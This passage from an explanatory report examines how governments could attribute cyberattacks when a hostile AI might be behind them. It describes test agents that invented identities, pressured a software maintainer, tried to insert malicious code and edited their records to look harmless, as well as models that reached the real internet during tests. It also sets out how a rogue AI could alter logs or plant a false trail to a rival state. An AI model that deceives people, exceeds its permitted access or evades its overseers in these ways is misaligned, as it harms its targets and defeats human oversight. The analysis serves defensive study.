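These officials knew that criminals were responsible, but they still lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. They also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on its developer's account of the risks. The developer had a reason to play down those risks, and so did the government, because turning against the company meant admitting the government's own failure.

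A threshold agreed beforehand would help with a visible attack, but a hostile AI that falsified a few reports might never cross it.

### What role-play cannot show

A briefer told RAND's players who the culprit was, so the exercise shows why officials would want a quick attribution but gives no evidence that they could get one in a week, or at all. The briefings were also honest, and no player had to wonder whether an AI had written the intelligence assessment in front of them. An exercise that included this doubt would have been harder and probably more realistic.

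The scenario's designers chose to emphasise loss of control, so the exercise cannot show how likely it is. A two-hour discussion also cannot reproduce exhaustion, ambition or the fear of being blamed for a war. In one of the four groups, only one of the 12 members had government experience. Smith and colleagues present the exercises as a way to explore a poorly understood problem, and they are useful for that because the gaps in planning they identified are real, even though the crisis was invented.

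### A model that invented people

Some of what the exercises left out can be checked against real events. On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had been testing seven models on simulated hacking challenges, with internet access on and some safety filters off. Staff then found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

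In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Other agents found and used accounts that one agent had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

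The unauthorised activity began on 25 July and continued for up to three days before the alert. The alert came from general monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring of the tests. Once staff looked, they stopped every run within an hour. They could attribute the attack almost immediately because they owned the machines and had the agents' transcripts.

In 2024 a Microsoft engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. Somebody calling himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly. Many experts suspected a state. If an AI agent had done the same thing from a rented server, the public evidence might have looked much the same. An outsider would have seen several people with suspicious accounts pushing bad code, and would probably have suspected criminals or a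 state.

AISI warns against overinterpreting the case. The agent was trying to complete a hacking task, and a mistake in the instructions sometimes made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its targets were real. However, nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

OpenAI's pause that September was even less visible from outside. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. An outsider would have had little to investigate, because a pause in training looks the same whether the cause is a dangerous model, a broken data centre or a change of plan. Governments learn about such an event mainly from the developer, as the ministers did in the European exercises.

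### Five outages and one break-in

Within a week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals or other attackers had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Officials had to counter outside speculation about causes ranging from malicious actors to unchecked AI, according to Kitson (2026), in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*.

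How suspicious five large outages in a week should look depends on how common such outages are. If they happen at random, once a week on average, a given week has about a 0.4 per cent chance of five or more, and a year has about a 17 per cent chance of at least one such week. If they happen only once a fortnight on average, the yearly chance falls to about 1 per cent, and such a week would be much more suspicious. No one keeps an agreed count of these outages, so the true rate is uncertain.

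The outages could also have a common cause without an attacker being behind them. AI tools have been finding software flaws, and organisations have been rushing to fix them, which can break other things. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) gives this as the officials' explanation. Similarly, Walker (2026) writes in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the outages probably aren't connected but that the weaknesses they reveal might be. The rush to fix flaws seems the best explanation so far, although it comes mostly from officials with a reason to calm people down.

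Meanwhile, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency discovered a real intrusion into a system that analyses public information, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The system was unclassified, but a security manager quoted by Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, pointed out that an intruder who sees what analysts search for learns their priorities and blind spots, as Havana did from Montes.

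An outsider would have struggled to tell the two stories apart. Starks lists the NSA among the agencies that had recently suffered intrusions, while The Straits Times reports the official statement that a cyberattack did not cause the NSA's outage. Both can be true if the intrusion and the outage were separate events. A hostile AI could go unnoticed in such a month without causing any of the outages, because people who have just been told five times that a failure was only a fault are likely to expect the same explanation again.

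### From a tool to a country

The hackers apparently used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer released in July 2026 for testing defences. On 24 November investigators did not know who was responsible, though some took the use of Artex as an early sign that China was involved. By 4 December American officials believed that hackers tied to China were most likely behind this breach and several others, including one at the FBI (Constantin 2026: *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Beijing routinely denies such accusations, and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to this one, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

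The use of Artex is by itself weak evidence of who is behind an intrusion. Chee (2026) reports in *AI tool Artex hijacked for hacking globally, drawing FBI warning* that hackers had copied the tool and were using it around the world. Its developer withdrew the public code in October, but copies still circulate. Suppose Artex turns up in 30 per cent of Chinese state intrusions and 20 per cent of all others. If investigators initially put the chance that China was responsible at 50 per cent, finding Artex would raise it only to 60 per cent. Officials presumably have better evidence. SpyCloud, a security firm, studied a server that the hackers appeared to have rented, and the agencies may have secret intelligence.

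Artex also has no AI model of its own and uses outside ones. In such an attack, one person may have written the tool, another may have adapted it, a company in a third country may run the model, and someone else may choose the target. Investigators who traced the model would find a company that had probably done nothing wrong. The traces leading to the tool's author, the person who adapted it and the company would look the same if no person had chosen the target.

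People's actions can also be mistaken for a hostile AI's. In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The thieves had prepared for months, using sham job interviews among other methods, and had hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), considered the use of that tool the only new part of the attack. A loss that large is soon noticed, but someone who saw only the tool's activity might have concluded that Binance's AI had turned against the company, when in fact people were directing it.

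### When AI reads the logs

Modern incidents leave more records than people can read. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the real internet during tests they had been told were simulations, Anthropic searched its records for others. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Reading them at five minutes each would have taken one person about 380 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

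This is only partly reassuring. A reviewer that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four known ones. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models, so it may share their blind spots. AISI combined automated scanning with manual analysis by experts, which is safer but much slower.

Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company defended itself with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Using another company's model avoids some shared faults, but an intelligence agency might be reluctant to show its logs to a Chinese model, and an American model may come from the same company as the model under suspicion.

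A hostile AI that could write to the logs could alter the evidence itself, so it would not need to fool the reviewer. Investigators can guard against this by sending records to storage that nobody can alter afterwards. They can also check evidence outside the network, such as electricity bills and the maintainer's memory of who contacted him.

### Accusing the wrong country

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Defense Department computers. Part of the trail led through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, before anyone had acted on that suspicion, investigators traced the break-ins to two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli who had coached them.

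A hostile AI could cause such an error on purpose. In the earlier example, there was a 46 per cent probability that a state was responsible and an 8 per cent probability that a hostile AI was. Suppose investigators find a tool associated with one foreign government. They put the chance of finding it at 0.5 if a state is responsible, 0.1 if criminals are, and zero if the cause is a fault. If a hostile AI would plant the tool as often as a state would use it, Bayes' rule raises the probability for a state to 75 per cent and for a hostile AI to 13 per cent. The planted tool has slightly increased suspicion of the AI, but few officials would notice with a rival state at 75 per cent.

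RAND's exercise suggests why an AI might lay a false trail to China. The players wanted to cooperate with China against a rogue AI, but their response to China would have ruled that out. A false trail would therefore protect the AI and set its two most capable opponents against each other.

If an attack also damages the suspected country, that is some evidence of the country's innocence, but not proof. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

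### Reporting duties and hotlines

Victims and developers each hold part of the evidence. The EU's NIS2 directive requires important organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a serious cyber incident, and to say whether they suspect a malicious act. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. In RAND's scenario, the agents had spread around the world after one week, less than half the 15-day reporting period.

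The two kinds of report would be most useful together. A hospital knows it is under attack but may not know that the attacker is an AI, while a developer may know that a model has escaped but not where it went. An office that received both reports could match them, much as TCS found the lost emergency calls in 2014 by comparing two counts. Matching would fail if the developer did not know its model was missing, or if someone had modified a freely downloadable model.

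The Paris Peace Forum (2026) finds that structured international reporting of how people misuse AI has lagged behind, and proposes a shared effort to map this misuse and brief governments. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, want the EU to monitor autonomous agents in real time, which would be faster than waiting for reports.

Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The model for such channels is the line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled.

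If a government says over a hotline that a rogue AI launched an attack, the other side has to decide whether to believe it, since a government that launched the attack itself could say the same. It would help to send evidence the recipient can test, such as a copy of the malicious program and the addresses it contacts, so that each country could search its own networks. Governments often hesitate to share such details because they can reveal how an agency found them. The hotline also needs protection from forgery, since an AI might be able to imitate the person on the other end.

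Calling another government also helps only if it answers. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and Beijing declined.
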